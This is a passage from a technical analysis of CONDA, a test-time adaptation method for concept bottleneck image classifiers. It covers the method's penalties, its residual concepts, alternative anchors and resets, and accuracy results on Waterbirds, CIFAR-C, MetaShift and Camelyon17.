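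| Target data | Images per batch | Pseudo-labels | Concept layer | Final layer | Residual concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 128 | 4.113 | 0.116 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 4.288 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 512 | 16.203 | 0.692 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 16.959 |
| Waterbirds | 32 | 0.064 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.186 |
| MetaShift | 32 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.188 |
| Camelyon17 | 64 | 0.387 | 0.089 | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.596 |

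Pseudo-labelling is the slowest step in every case because it includes running the backbone. An unadapted classifier also runs the backbone, so the time adaptation adds is closer to that of the three updates, which together take 0.11 to 0.76 seconds per batch. Pseudo-labelling took about 32 milliseconds per image on the CIFAR datasets and only 2 on Waterbirds, although the network and image sizes were the same. The difference must come from something else, such as how the program loads the data.

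### Noise and changed backgrounds

Aligning concept scores makes sense when the concepts in the images have stayed the same. The noisy image of the duck on the lake should score about as high on "water" as source images of waterbirds do, so raising its score from 0.6 towards 0.8 corrects an error.

For a duck in a forest, matching the source scores is the wrong goal. Suppose the concept layer works perfectly and gives this duck 0.2 on "water" and 0.6 on "webbed feet". Its scores are at a distance of 36 from source waterbirds, which were always on water, and 4 from source landbirds. The table shows how one step of the same size as before changes each image's scores.

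| Image | Pseudo-label | Loss before | "Water" | "Webbed feet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy duck on a lake | waterbird | −1.22 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.43 |
| Duck in a forest | waterbird | 2.20 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Duck in a forest | landbird | −2.20 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.55 |

Alignment raises the "water" score of a picture without water when the pseudo-label is correct, and lowers the "webbed feet" score of a bird that has them when it is wrong. Both scores were accurate, so any change makes them worse. Better pseudo-labels would not solve this problem, because even if every pseudo-label were correct and alignment succeeded completely, forest ducks would average 0.8 on "water" and sparrows photographed over lakes would average 0.2. The "water" vector would then have to respond to the bird instead of the background, like the vector e₂ in the earlier four-feature example.

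Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, make a similar distinction for ordinary networks. They use "measurement shift" for changes, such as a new scanner, stain or lighting, that a network can handle by recovering the features it extracted from the source data. They keep the final layer fixed and adapt the feature extractor until the distribution of each feature matches a stored histogram. They exclude shifts in which the source model relied on a shortcut that no longer works, because restoring the old features would also restore the shortcut.

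Eastwood and colleagues use tissue slides from a new hospital as an example of this kind of measurement shift. But with a concept bank of colours, alignment would pull a correct "pink" score back towards the scores from the old hospitals. This might improve the diagnosis, since the stain is unrelated to cancer, but the "pink" score would no longer describe how pink the slide is.

The loss does not distinguish between scores that differ from the source because the concept layer is wrong and scores that differ because the picture has changed. Alignment treats both differences as errors, and how much it reduces them depends on how strongly the Frobenius penalty limits changes to the concept vectors.

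## Keeping adapted concepts close to the originals

The Frobenius penalty, which limits how far CONDA's alignment step can change the concept bank C, is the squared distance between C and the source bank C_s, multiplied by a strength λ_frob:

λ_frob ‖C − C_s‖²

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, so ‖C − C_s‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of C and C_s.

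### The cost of turning a concept vector

If concept vector i keeps length one and turns by an angle θ_i, the squared distance between its old and new positions is 2 − 2 cos θ_i. Summing over the bank gives

λ_frob ‖C − C_s‖² = 2λ_frob Σ (1 − cos θ_i)

| Turn | Squared distance | Penalty at λ_frob = 0.1 | Penalty at λ_frob = 5 | Largest possible change in a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
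| 30° | 0.268 | 0.027 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| 60° | 1.000 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes a feature vector of length one. In the earlier example, "water" scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, so turning the concept by 10 degrees could move a score by 1.7 standard deviations. For small angles, the penalty grows with the square of the angle, so many small turns add less penalty than one large turn of the same total angle. Turning 33 concepts by 10 degrees each adds about the same penalty as turning one concept by 60 degrees.

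The formula with angles holds only while the vectors keep length one. Choi and colleagues start with vectors of that length, but their published algorithm does not restore it after an update. For a vector of length s turned by an angle θ, the squared distance from the original is (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − cos θ). Shrinking a concept vector to zero, which removes the concept from the model, gives a squared distance of 1, the same as turning it by 60 degrees. Lengthening a vector by half gives 0.25, although the ranking of images on that concept stays the same.

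### Accuracy at different strengths

Choi and colleagues varied λ_frob on one dataset for each type of shift. On CIFAR-10-C images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, a value of 0.1 worked best. At 0.001 the concept vectors moved so far that adaptation became unstable, and at 10 they could not move enough to correct the disturbed scores.

On Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are swapped, moving the concept vectors reduced worst-group accuracy (the lower of the two class accuracies) almost to zero at every penalty strength below 1. At a strength of 10, the classifier kept roughly the accuracy it had before adaptation, so the penalty helped only by preventing the update.

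Those results come from updating the concept layer alone. When CONDA also updated the final layer and the residual concepts, its accuracy depended little on λ_frob under either shift.

### How long a change lasts

The penalty also determines how much of one batch's update survives into the next. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, each step changes the difference between the two banks as follows:

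new (C − C_s) = (1 − 2ηλ_frob) × old (C − C_s) − η × gradient of the alignment loss

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − 2ηλ_frob of the existing difference. The table applies this factor to the published settings, assuming stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum.

| Target data | Optimiser and learning rate | λ_frob | Kept after one step | Kept after one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C | Adam, 0.01 | 0.1 | – | – |
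| Camelyon17 | SGD, 0.01 | 0.5 | 99% | 82% |
| Waterbirds | SGD, 0.1 | 2.5 | 50% | under 0.001% |
| MetaShift | SGD, 0.1 | 5.0 | 0% | 0% |

On MetaShift, each step cancels the concept bank's whole existing difference from the source before adding a new one, so the bank is never more than one gradient step from the source. CONDA carries its parameters over from batch to batch, but with these settings the concept layer on MetaShift and Waterbirds behaves much like one that is reset to its source values before every batch.

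The same calculation may explain why a strength of at least 1 was needed on Waterbirds. At 1, about 1% of a difference remains after a batch of 20 steps. At 0.1, 67% remains, and harmful updates can build up over the 91 batches. A weaker penalty also lets the bank move further within each batch, so the ablation cannot separate the effect of this movement from that of the buildup. At 10, the factor is −1. If the alignment gradient stayed constant, the bank would alternate between the source and a point one step away, and would be back at the source after 20 steps. This fits the finding that a strength of 10 left accuracy roughly unchanged.

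The calculation does not apply to the CIFAR datasets, because the Adam optimiser rescales each entry's gradient. Adam's first step moves every entry by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. With 768 entries and a learning rate of 0.01, a concept vector moves by about 0.28, which can turn it by 15 degrees. A strength of 0.1 with Adam therefore cannot be compared directly with a strength of 2.5 with SGD.

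The right penalty strength also depends on the number of concepts. The alignment loss depends on distances summed over all the concepts, so each concept's share of the gradient tends to shrink as the bank grows, while the penalty on each vector stays the same. A strength that suits a bank of 170 concepts would constrain the vectors of an 8-concept bank less.

### Choosing the strength without labels

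Even with these differences, the published values vary with the type of shift. They are lowest for the corrupted CIFAR images, higher for Camelyon17, and highest for the two datasets with changed backgrounds. Someone deploying a classifier may not know which type of shift to expect. If only the concept layer adapts, a wrong guess can do serious harm, because a strength of 0.1 was best for noise but ruined accuracy on one class of Waterbirds.

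This is less of a problem for accuracy because the full method has low sensitivity. Choi and colleagues tested that sensitivity on only one corruption and one dataset with changed backgrounds, but it may be low because the final layer adapts after the concept layer and can learn new weights for whatever scores it receives.

The ablation measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how λ_frob affects the concepts. Two values of λ_frob can lead to the same accuracy with very different concept banks, one close to the source and one far away. If accuracy really depends so little on λ_frob, a deployer who wants to read or correct the concept scores loses little by choosing a large value, which at least limits how far any score can move from its source definition. The exception is heavy noise, where the source vectors already give wrong scores.

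For ordinary networks, *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) gives a rule for setting the penalty strength without labels. The rule makes the penalty proportional to the square of the share of images on which the adapted and source networks make different predictions. Using a fixed strength instead lowered average accuracy only from 38.3% to 37.9%. The rule would not solve the problem for a concept layer, because noise and new backgrounds can both cause disagreement but call for opposite strengths.

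### Close vectors and faithful scores

The penalty measures how far a concept vector has moved, but a faithful repair sometimes has to move it a long way. In the earlier example with four features, noise moved the information about water and webbed feet from the first two features to the last two. The table compares several repairs by the squared distance between the old and new vectors and by the squared change in a target image's scores. In every row, the new scores match those of source images of the same class, as alignment requires.

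| Shift | New "water" vector | New "webbed feet" vector | Names correct on target images? | Change in vectors | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | e₃ | e₄ | yes | 4 | 2 |
| Noise | e₄ | e₃ | no, exchanged | 4 | 2 |
| Noise | e₁ + e₃ | e₂ + e₄ | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Noise | e₁ + ½(e₃ + e₄) | e₂ + ½(e₃ + e₄) | no, mixed | 1 | 2 |
| Swapped backgrounds | e₂ | e₂ | no, both measure feet | 2 | 4 |

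Replacing both vectors with e₃ and e₄ is faithful and incurs a penalty of 4, while making the "water" score measure webbed feet incurs a penalty of only 2. A penalty weak enough to allow the faithful repair therefore also allows the unfaithful one. Among vectors that satisfy alignment on the swapped backgrounds, e₂ is the closest to the old "water" vector, so minimizing the penalty selects it.

The penalty does help to prevent forgetting. The vectors e₁ + e₃ and e₂ + e₄, which handle both clean and noisy images, have half the penalty of e₃ and e₄ because they keep the old directions. But the repair for noise with the smallest penalty, 1, adds the same mixture of water and feet to both vectors. Water and feet always occur together in the noisy batch, so alignment does not require separating them, and the penalty is lower for the mixture. If noisy images with swapped backgrounds followed, the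 two parts of the mixture would cancel and both scores would be zero.

Penalising the change in scores instead of vectors gives a different order. The penalty would be

λ × average of ‖Cφ(x) − C_sφ(x)‖²

over the target images x. The unfaithful "water" repair now costs 4, twice as much as any of the repairs for noise. This is an improvement, but the penalty cannot tell the faithful repairs for noise from the exchanged or mixed ones, because all of them change the scores by the same amount. It also resists every repair for noise, since the purpose of such a repair is to change scores that are wrong.

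### Other ways to hold a model near its source

Researchers have developed several other anchors for ordinary networks. In the formulas below, θ stands for the parameters, θ_S stands for their source values, and i indexes the individual parameters.

| Anchor | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | add λ Σ (θ_i − θ_S,i)² to the loss | keep all parameters near their starting point |
| Fisher weighting | add λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_S,i)² to the loss | protect the parameters that matter most for predictions |
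| Random restoration | set θ_i to θ_S,i with probability p | undo accumulated errors |
| Averaged teacher | θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ | provide steadier pseudo-labels |
| Periodic reset | set θ to θ_S every T steps | limit how long an error can last |

L2-SP comes from transfer learning, where it keeps a network near its pretrained weights during fine-tuning on labelled data. CONDA's Frobenius penalty has the same form but applies only to the concept bank.

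EATA, a relative of Tent that adapts on low-entropy images, weights each parameter's penalty by its Fisher information F_i, which can be estimated by averaging the squared gradients of the network's log-probabilities. A parameter with a large F_i has a strong effect on the predictions and gets a strong penalty. In a concept-based classifier, this weighting would fail to protect concepts that the final layer doesn't use. The gradient for a concept vector contains that concept's weights in the final layer, so a concept with zero weight for every class has zero Fisher information. Its vector could turn in any direction without any penalty, and someone reading its score would not know that the vector had changed. The plain Frobenius penalty protects used and unused concepts equally.

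CoTTA, which started much of the research on changing target data in 2022, combines random restoration with an averaged teacher. After each update, it returns a random fraction p of the parameters to their source values. On average, this shrinks the distance from the source by p, just as the Frobenius penalty shrinks it by 2ηλ_frob. CONDA's settings for Camelyon17 correspond to p = 0.01. Unlike the penalty, CoTTA restores single entries at random, so a partly restored concept vector might point in a direction that neither the source bank nor the adapted bank contained. Restoring whole rows of C would avoid this. Maharana and colleagues also describe PETAL, which restores only the parameters with low Fisher information. In a concept bank, it would return the vectors of unused concepts to the source and let the influential ones drift.

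CoTTA's teacher is a second copy of the network whose parameters are a running average of the adapted ones. The teacher changes more slowly, so its pseudo-labels are steadier, but nothing keeps it close to the source model, so it can drift too. CONDA would gain little from such a teacher because its pseudo-labels already come from predictors that never change.

### Resets and long streams

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* tested how TPT performs when it is reset less often or not at all. TPT adds learnable tokens to CLIP's text prompts and adjusts them to each image while both encoders stay frozen. It normally resets the tokens after every image. With longer intervals between resets, accuracy declined over the stream, and the decline grew with the interval. Without any resets, TPT did well on the first 500 images, but its accuracy fell below 10% within four 500-image windows and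 ended at about 3%.

The proposed explanation is that early mistakes enter the parameters and later updates reinforce those mistakes. CONDA's fixed pseudo-labels partly prevent this, but they can still be wrong in the same way across many batches. When that happens, only the penalty keeps the error from accumulating in the concept bank.

Lim and colleagues compared several anchors on much longer streams, in which one type of image corruption gradually changes into another. All the methods adapted a ResNet-50. The table shows percentage accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

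| Method | Anchor | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | none | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | Fisher weighting | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| CoTTA | random restoration and averaged teacher | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ETA with RDumb | full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | partial resets when needed | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

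ETA is EATA without the Fisher penalty, so comparing the second and third rows shows the penalty's effect. The penalty doubled accuracy at the medium level but did not prevent collapse at the hard level, where simple resets did much better. Repeated bad gradients can outweigh a penalty for drifting from the source model, whereas a reset removes their effects completely. CoTTA also trains on a different loss, so its poor results are weaker evidence about its anchors. When the stream repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, CoTTA's accuracy rose from 18.8% on the first pass to 37.2% on the last.

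But accuracy drops after each full reset and takes time to recover. ASR, the method of Lim and colleagues, resets only when the network's predictions become concentrated on fewer classes than usual. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first, and resets more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. In a concept-based classifier, this order would reset the final layer before the concept layer. That might restore accuracy, but it could leave concept vectors that have drifted from the concepts they are named after.

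*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another warning sign, designed for models that receive one image at a time. The method covers parts of each image and measures how much the entropy of the prediction changes. If the running average of this change exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, the method restores the source weights. Its error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity was 10.8%, the lowest among the methods compared in the paper.

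Adding resets to CONDA would require no extra storage for the concept layer, because the penalty already uses a stored copy of C_s. It is not known whether CONDA needs resets. Its longest test, on Camelyon17, has about 1,330 batches, all from one hospital, while Lim and colleagues tested their networks on up to 110,000 batches of changing corruptions.

### Anchors tried on concept layers

Published work has tested few of these anchors on a concept layer. CONDA tests one of them, the squared distance between concept vectors. The results above for Fisher weighting, random restoration, averaged teachers and resets all come from ordinary networks or CLIP.

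*CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) tests an anchor on concept scores in a related setting, where new classes arrive in phases with labelled images and the old images are no longer available. In each phase, the method records the old concept layer's scores for the new images before retraining the layer. It rewards the new layer for giving each old concept a similar pattern of scores across those images. The comparison rescales each concept's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so changing which images score high lowers the reward, but stretching a concept vector does not.

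The anchor had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100 divided into ten phases, average accuracy was 68.8% with the anchor and 68.2% without it. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 48.7% with the anchor and 48.3% without it. These figures do not measure how well the anchor preserved the concepts.

Javadi and colleagues also train every concept, old or new, on a vision-language model's ratings, as in the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues. This ties each concept's score to its name instead of its old vector, and it needs only images and concept names, which are available during test-time adaptation. If noise changes how the features represent water, this training could move the "water" vector to match, a move that the Frobenius penalty discourages. It would work only as well as the vision-language model recognises water in noisy images.

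He et al. wrote in 2025 that no one had explored how to improve a concept bottleneck at test time while preserving its concept predictions. CONDA had already kept adapted concept vectors close to the originals, but the ablation that tested this did not measure whether the concept predictions stayed correct.

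## Adapting the final layer and adding new concepts

After adjusting the concept bank C, CONDA freezes it and retrains the final layer's weights W and biases b on the same batch. It minimises

−(batch average of log p_ŷ(x)) + (λ_sparse / mL) Σ (α|w| + (1 − α)w²)

where p_ŷ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the pseudo-label ŷ, and the sum runs over all m × L weights. The first term, the cross-entropy, falls as the classifier comes to agree with the pseudo-labels. The second is an elastic-net penalty. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the same penalty, also with α = 0.99, to fit the final layer on source data.

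The absolute-value part of the penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, so weights that contribute little to the predictions shrink to zero. The squared part favours sharing weight among concepts that occur together. For example, a weight of 2 on "lake" has the same total absolute value as weights of 1 on both "lake" and "waves", but its square is 4, while the squares of the two smaller weights add up to 2. With α = 0.99 this preference is weak, since the squared part supplies only 4% of the pull on a weight of 2.

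### Moving weight from the background to the bird

The earlier example with swapped backgrounds shows how the update works. Waterbirds now score −1 on "water" and 1 on "webbed feet", and landbirds score the reverse. The source weights are 2 and 1, so a waterbird gets a class score of −2 + 1 = −1, which gives "waterbird" a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27%.

If the pseudo-label is "waterbird", the error is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. A gradient step changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, the error and the concept score. Choi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for Waterbirds, so the weight on "water" falls by 0.073 and the weight on "webbed feet" rises by 0.073. Landbirds with correct pseudo-labels produce the same change. The table continues the calculation, ignoring the penalty.

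| Steps | Weight on "water" | Weight on "webbed feet" | Class score of a target waterbird | Probability of "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.07 | −0.85 | 30% |
| 8 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 0.93 | 72% |

The predictions become correct at the eighth step, well within the 20 steps for one batch. The weight on "water" keeps falling afterwards, because more confident predictions always lower the cross-entropy. It reaches zero in the sixth batch and then turns negative, so water counts as evidence for a landbird. In this example the classifier also stays correct on the original backgrounds, because the two weights always add up to 3. Without "webbed feet" in the concept bank, this would not be guaranteed.

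Some wrong pseudo-labels would do no harm here. If a random 40% were wrong, the weights would settle where the classifier gives the right class a probability of 60%, so every prediction would still be correct. The classifier can't fit the individual wrong labels with only two weights, but it may be able to with the weights for a bank of 200 concepts.

For example, updating only the final layer on the noisy photographs of animals on shelves lowered average accuracy from 89.0% to 71.3%, and accuracy on the worse class from 85.0% to 47.6%. The zero-shot predictor, one of the two sources of pseudo-labels, scored 70.5% and 46.0%. The final layer had apparently learned to reproduce much of that predictor's behaviour, including its mistakes.

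### A penalty that ignores the source weights

The Frobenius penalty pulls the concept bank towards its source values, but the elastic net pulls the final layer's weights towards zero. The source weights serve only as the starting point for the first batch. Weights of −2 and 2 incur the same penalty, whereas a Frobenius-style anchor would add 16λ to the loss for changing one to the other. The final layer can therefore reverse a background's association with a class without increasing the penalty. This helps when the old association has reversed, because an anchor would slow the correction.

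The penalty also shrinks the weights of concepts that never appear in the target data. Suppose the source model gives "snow" a weight of 0.4, but the "snow" score is zero in every target photograph. The cross-entropy then has no effect on this weight, and only the penalty changes it. With 200 concepts, two classes and the Waterbirds settings, the weight loses about 0.005 per batch and reaches zero after about 80 of the 91 batches. The classifier could then no longer use snow if winter photographs arrived later, even though the target data gave no evidence against the weight. An anchor to the source values would have kept the weight at 0.4.

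The biases have no penalty. In an unshuffled stream, a long run of waterbirds could raise the "waterbird" bias with every batch, and only later landbirds would lower it.

Choi and colleagues found that accuracy depended little on λ_sparse, except at very high values. They measured this accuracy on the target images in the test, and a weight on "snow" could fall to zero without changing it.

### Residual concepts

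Neither update helps if the bank lacks a concept that the target data require. CONDA's third step therefore trains r new concept vectors, the rows of a matrix C̃, together with their own weights W̃ and biases b̃. The class scores become

f(x) = WCφ(x) + b + W̃C̃φ(x) + b̃

Suppose "water" is the only concept in the bank, with a weight of 2. On swapped backgrounds, a waterbird has a class score of −2. Adding a residual concept that measures webbed feet, with a weight of 3, raises this score to 1. On the original backgrounds, the waterbird's score is now 5. The classifier is therefore right in both settings, and "water" keeps its meaning.

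CONDA may not reach this solution, because it updates the final layer first. That update alone would turn the weight on "water" negative in the second batch, leaving less error for the residual concept to correct. The residual concepts also start from random values, which affect the class scores while the final layer trains on the first batch. Initializing W̃ and b̃ to zero would avoid this.

The r new concepts add at most r directions to the features the classifier can use. With 200 original and five residual concepts, the rows of WC + W̃C̃ span at most 205 of the 768 dimensions.

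Training can freely choose the directions of the residual concepts. With two classes, the difference between the class scores depends on a single weight vector in feature space. One residual concept can add whatever the named concepts leave out of that vector, so it is enough to turn the model into any linear classifier on the features. With L classes, L − 1 residual concepts are enough, which means 9 for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. The usual five could therefore completely override the named concepts on Waterbirds, MetaShift and Camelyon17, which have two classes each.

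Two terms in the loss are meant to make the new vectors useful as concepts:

cross-entropy + λ_sim × (similarity) − λ_coh × (coherence)

Similarity is the average cosine between new and existing vectors plus the average cosine between pairs of new vectors. Coherence is the average score of each residual concept on the k images in the batch that score highest on it, where k is half the average number of images per class. So k is 8 for Waterbirds and 2 or 3 for CIFAR-100. The loss has no elastic net for W̃ and no anchor for C̃.

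Choi and colleagues adapted the coherence term from Yeh and colleagues, who applied it to patches of images. CONDA uses the feature vector of the whole image, so eight high-scoring images may share a beak, or just as easily a species or a background. Anything common to all the images also raises this term but does not help tell the classes apart.

### Opposite vectors and the cosine term

The similarity term should discourage redundant concepts, but it minimises the cosine itself, which is lowest for opposite vectors. A residual vector opposite to "water" always gives the negative of the "water" score, so it adds nothing that the final layer couldn't achieve by changing the weight on "water".

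| Residual vector compared with "water" | Cosine | Squared cosine | Adds a direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 1 | 1 | no |
| at 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| at 90° | 0 | 0 | yes |
| opposite | −1 | 1 | no |

Minimising the squared cosine would correct this, since it is lowest at a right angle.

The averages are also a problem. For a given new vector, the average cosine with the bank depends only on the mean of the bank's unit vectors. If one of five residual concepts is a copy of "water", and "water" is at right angles to the other 199 concepts, the copy adds only 0.0001 to the loss at the Waterbirds setting of λ_sim = 0.1. Among the residual vectors themselves, the average cosine is lowest when they add up to zero. Each vector is then the negative of the sum of the others, so five vectors provide only four independent directions, and two provide only one.

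Yeh and colleagues also penalise the plain inner product between concept vectors, but in their method an opposite vector can be informative. They set scores below a threshold to zero, so a "water" concept would score zero for every image well below the threshold, while the opposite vector could still distinguish among those images. CONDA's scores are purely linear, with no threshold, so an opposite vector would add no information.

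The flaw probably had little effect on the published accuracies, which barely changed with λ_sim except at very high values. It matters more for someone who reads the residual concepts and assumes that each one describes something new.

### Small gains at test time

Adding residual concepts improved accuracy up to r = 5, after which the gains levelled off. In two-class tasks such as Waterbirds, one residual concept is enough to represent every possible linear classifier, so the gains from adding more must have another cause. The extra concepts may make training easier or average out the effects of random starting values.

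Choi and colleagues suggest choosing r by adding concepts until a new vector has a cosine above 0.9 with an earlier residual vector (an angle of less than 26 degrees). This rule would detect near-copies among the residual concepts, but not residual vectors that point in opposite directions or copy concepts in the original bank. The paper also compares the residual concepts with automatically assigned captions on Waterbirds, where the match was best at r = 4 and accuracy was highest at r = 5.

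The table compares CONDA with and without residual concepts. The CIFAR-10-C images have three kinds of noise.

| Target data | Average accuracy, without (%) | Average accuracy, with (%) | Worst class, without (%) | Worst class, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 93.96 | 94.57 | 91.61 | 93.25 |
| CIFAR-10-C, noise | 81.89 | 82.27 | 64.63 | 66.54 |

The gains are small. MetaShift has 541 target images, so 0.61 points is about three images. In Choi and colleagues' main results, the full method with the same type of concept bank averaged 93.69% on MetaShift, 0.88 points below the figure in this comparison, and that difference is larger than the apparent benefit of residual concepts. The larger gains for the worst class are more encouraging, but they are reported without error margins.

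Choi and colleagues also grouped the predictions by confidence. They found that residual concepts mostly changed low-confidence predictions, which were often wrong, and interpret this as the residual concepts correcting mistakes. However, any small change to the class scores, even a random one, will mainly affect predictions close to the boundary between classes. MetaShift has only two classes, so every changed prediction goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The net gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence of correction than the pattern by confidence.

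### Residuals learned from labelled data

Yuksekgonul and colleagues had earlier introduced PCBM-h, a hybrid that adds an ordinary linear classifier on the features φ(x) beside the concept bottleneck. They train the concept-based classifier, freeze it, and then fit the extra classifier to labelled source data so that the sum of the two classifiers' outputs predicts the class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with concept banks built from example images.

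| Task | Concepts only | PCBM-h | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Birds, 200 species | 58.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 |

These gains are far larger than CONDA's, but the comparison is uneven because PCBM-h learns from true labels, while CONDA learns from pseudo-labels. CONDA also adds its residual concepts after two other updates, whereas PCBM-h starts from a classifier that has had no other correction.

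In a two-class task, PCBM-h and five residual concepts can represent exactly the same classifiers. With 768 features, PCBM-h adds 1,538 parameters and the five residual concepts add 3,852. With 100 classes, PCBM-h adds 76,900 parameters and the residual concepts add only 4,440, but they can then represent only some of the classifiers that PCBM-h can.

The extra classifier can make human corrections less effective. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained models on images in which an object always appeared with an unrelated one, such as tables with dogs. They then removed the weight on the misleading concept and rescaled the others. Accuracy on new images rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the plain model, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% for PCBM-h, whose extra classifier could still use information about dogs. But when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove in related tasks, the two models gained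 almost equally, 9.9 and 9.4 points. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise found no significant difference in how quickly the hybrid and plain models improved as concept scores were corrected by hand, though the hybrid predicted slightly better.

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the added capacity interpretable. They train residual vectors on labelled data, much like CONDA's, and then replace them all, one at a time, with concepts from a large list of nouns and adjectives represented by CLIP's text vectors. Each replacement starts as a vector near the average of the existing concept vectors. One loss pulls it towards the nearest entries in the list, while the classification loss keeps it useful for the task. In one case the method added "nectar", which helped to separate honeybees from dragonflies.

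On CIFAR-100, this method reached 67.9% with 372 original concepts and 15 new ones, compared with 66.8% for PCBM-h and 70.0% for a linear classifier on the features. The methods used different concept banks, so the new concepts do not explain the whole difference between them. Comparing accuracy before and after adding concepts shows their effect more clearly. Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 66.2% on one set of annotated images, but only from 59.9% to 62.4% on the 200 bird species, for which the list had few words that were specific enough. When Shang and colleagues added residual vectors to a label-free bottleneck on CIFAR-10, the gains levelled off at about 15 vectors.

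The loss that pulls vectors towards the word list doesn't need labels, so CONDA could use it with any backbone that has a text encoder. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* changes the concepts after training in another way, using a hypernetwork (a network that produces parameters for another network). It can replace the entire concept set without fully retraining the model.

### Measuring reliance on the residual concepts

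An accuracy gain from an added input does not prove that a concept was missing. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) points out that a linear final layer may need extra information even when the concepts determine the class, as in the earlier odd-or-even task. An added input can then supply the answer directly. The paper calls any path that bypasses the concepts in this way a "sidechannel". In the extreme case, a single extra input encodes the class, and the weights are easy to read but the named concepts explain nothing about the prediction.

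Debot and Marra measure this reliance by replacing the sidechannel's output with a value that does not depend on the input, then counting how often the prediction stays the same. Leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their sidechannels. Penalizing the difference between predictions made with and without this replacement made the models depend more on their concepts.

Someone using CONDA could apply this measure without labels by replacing each residual concept's score with its average over the target images. Choi and colleagues similarly compare predictions with and without residual concepts, but they use two separately adapted models. Removing the residual concepts from a model that has already adapted could change more predictions, because its final layer adapted while they were present.

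## The two layers compared in experiments

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA on two sets of corrupted photographs, two sets with changed backgrounds, and tissue slides from a new hospital. For each dataset, they built three classifiers that shared a backbone but had different concept banks, and measured accuracy on the target images before and after adaptation. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

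The backbone was CLIP's ViT-L/14 for Waterbirds and MetaShift, and BiomedCLIP for the Camelyon17 slides. For the CIFAR datasets, it was a variant of ViT-L/14 with extra training against small pixel changes designed to mislead it. The corruption tests therefore combine an unusually robust backbone with mild corruption (severity two out of five).

The example-image banks follow Yuksekgonul and colleagues. For CIFAR, the examples came from Broden, a public collection of annotated visual concepts. The Waterbirds bank covers nature, colours and textures, the MetaShift bank adds city scenes and household objects, and the Camelyon17 bank has only colours and textures. The unnamed banks, learned by the method of Yeh and colleagues, have the same sizes, except on MetaShift, where Choi and colleagues stopped at 100 concepts because larger banks were very redundant. The language-model banks follow Oikarinen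 and colleagues.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on the target images before and after the full procedure. The zero-shot predictor and the linear classifier supply CONDA's pseudo-labels.

| Target data | Zero-shot predictor | Linear classifier | Example-image bank | Unnamed bank | Language-model bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.68 | 84.11 | 82.61 → 84.38 | 89.76 → 85.14 | 81.22 → 84.56 |
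| CIFAR-100-C | 51.90 | 55.30 | 51.53 → 53.88 | 72.33 → 70.82 | 52.16 → 54.79 |
| Waterbirds | 61.06 | 54.10 | 32.03 → 60.69 | 45.03 → 61.11 | 46.18 → 62.71 |
| MetaShift | 94.65 | 80.39 | 84.45 → 93.69 | 90.53 → 93.81 | 83.72 → 93.90 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.55 | 93.69 | 89.71 → 91.20 | 95.01 → 92.54 | 91.75 → 93.16 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 cases, and all three drops occurred with the unnamed bank. Across all 15, accuracy rose by an average of 5.9 points, but Waterbirds accounts for more than two thirds of that gain. The paper's headline gain of up to 28% is the Waterbirds result with the example-image bank. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models*, an earlier workshop paper by Choi et al., reported an average gain of 15.15%.

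Accuracy on the worst class rose in only ten cases. With the example-image bank, it rose from 27.8% to 43.0% on Waterbirds and from 73.9% to 92.0% on MetaShift. On CIFAR-100-C, it fell slightly with every bank, and with the example-image bank it was below 3% both before and after adaptation.

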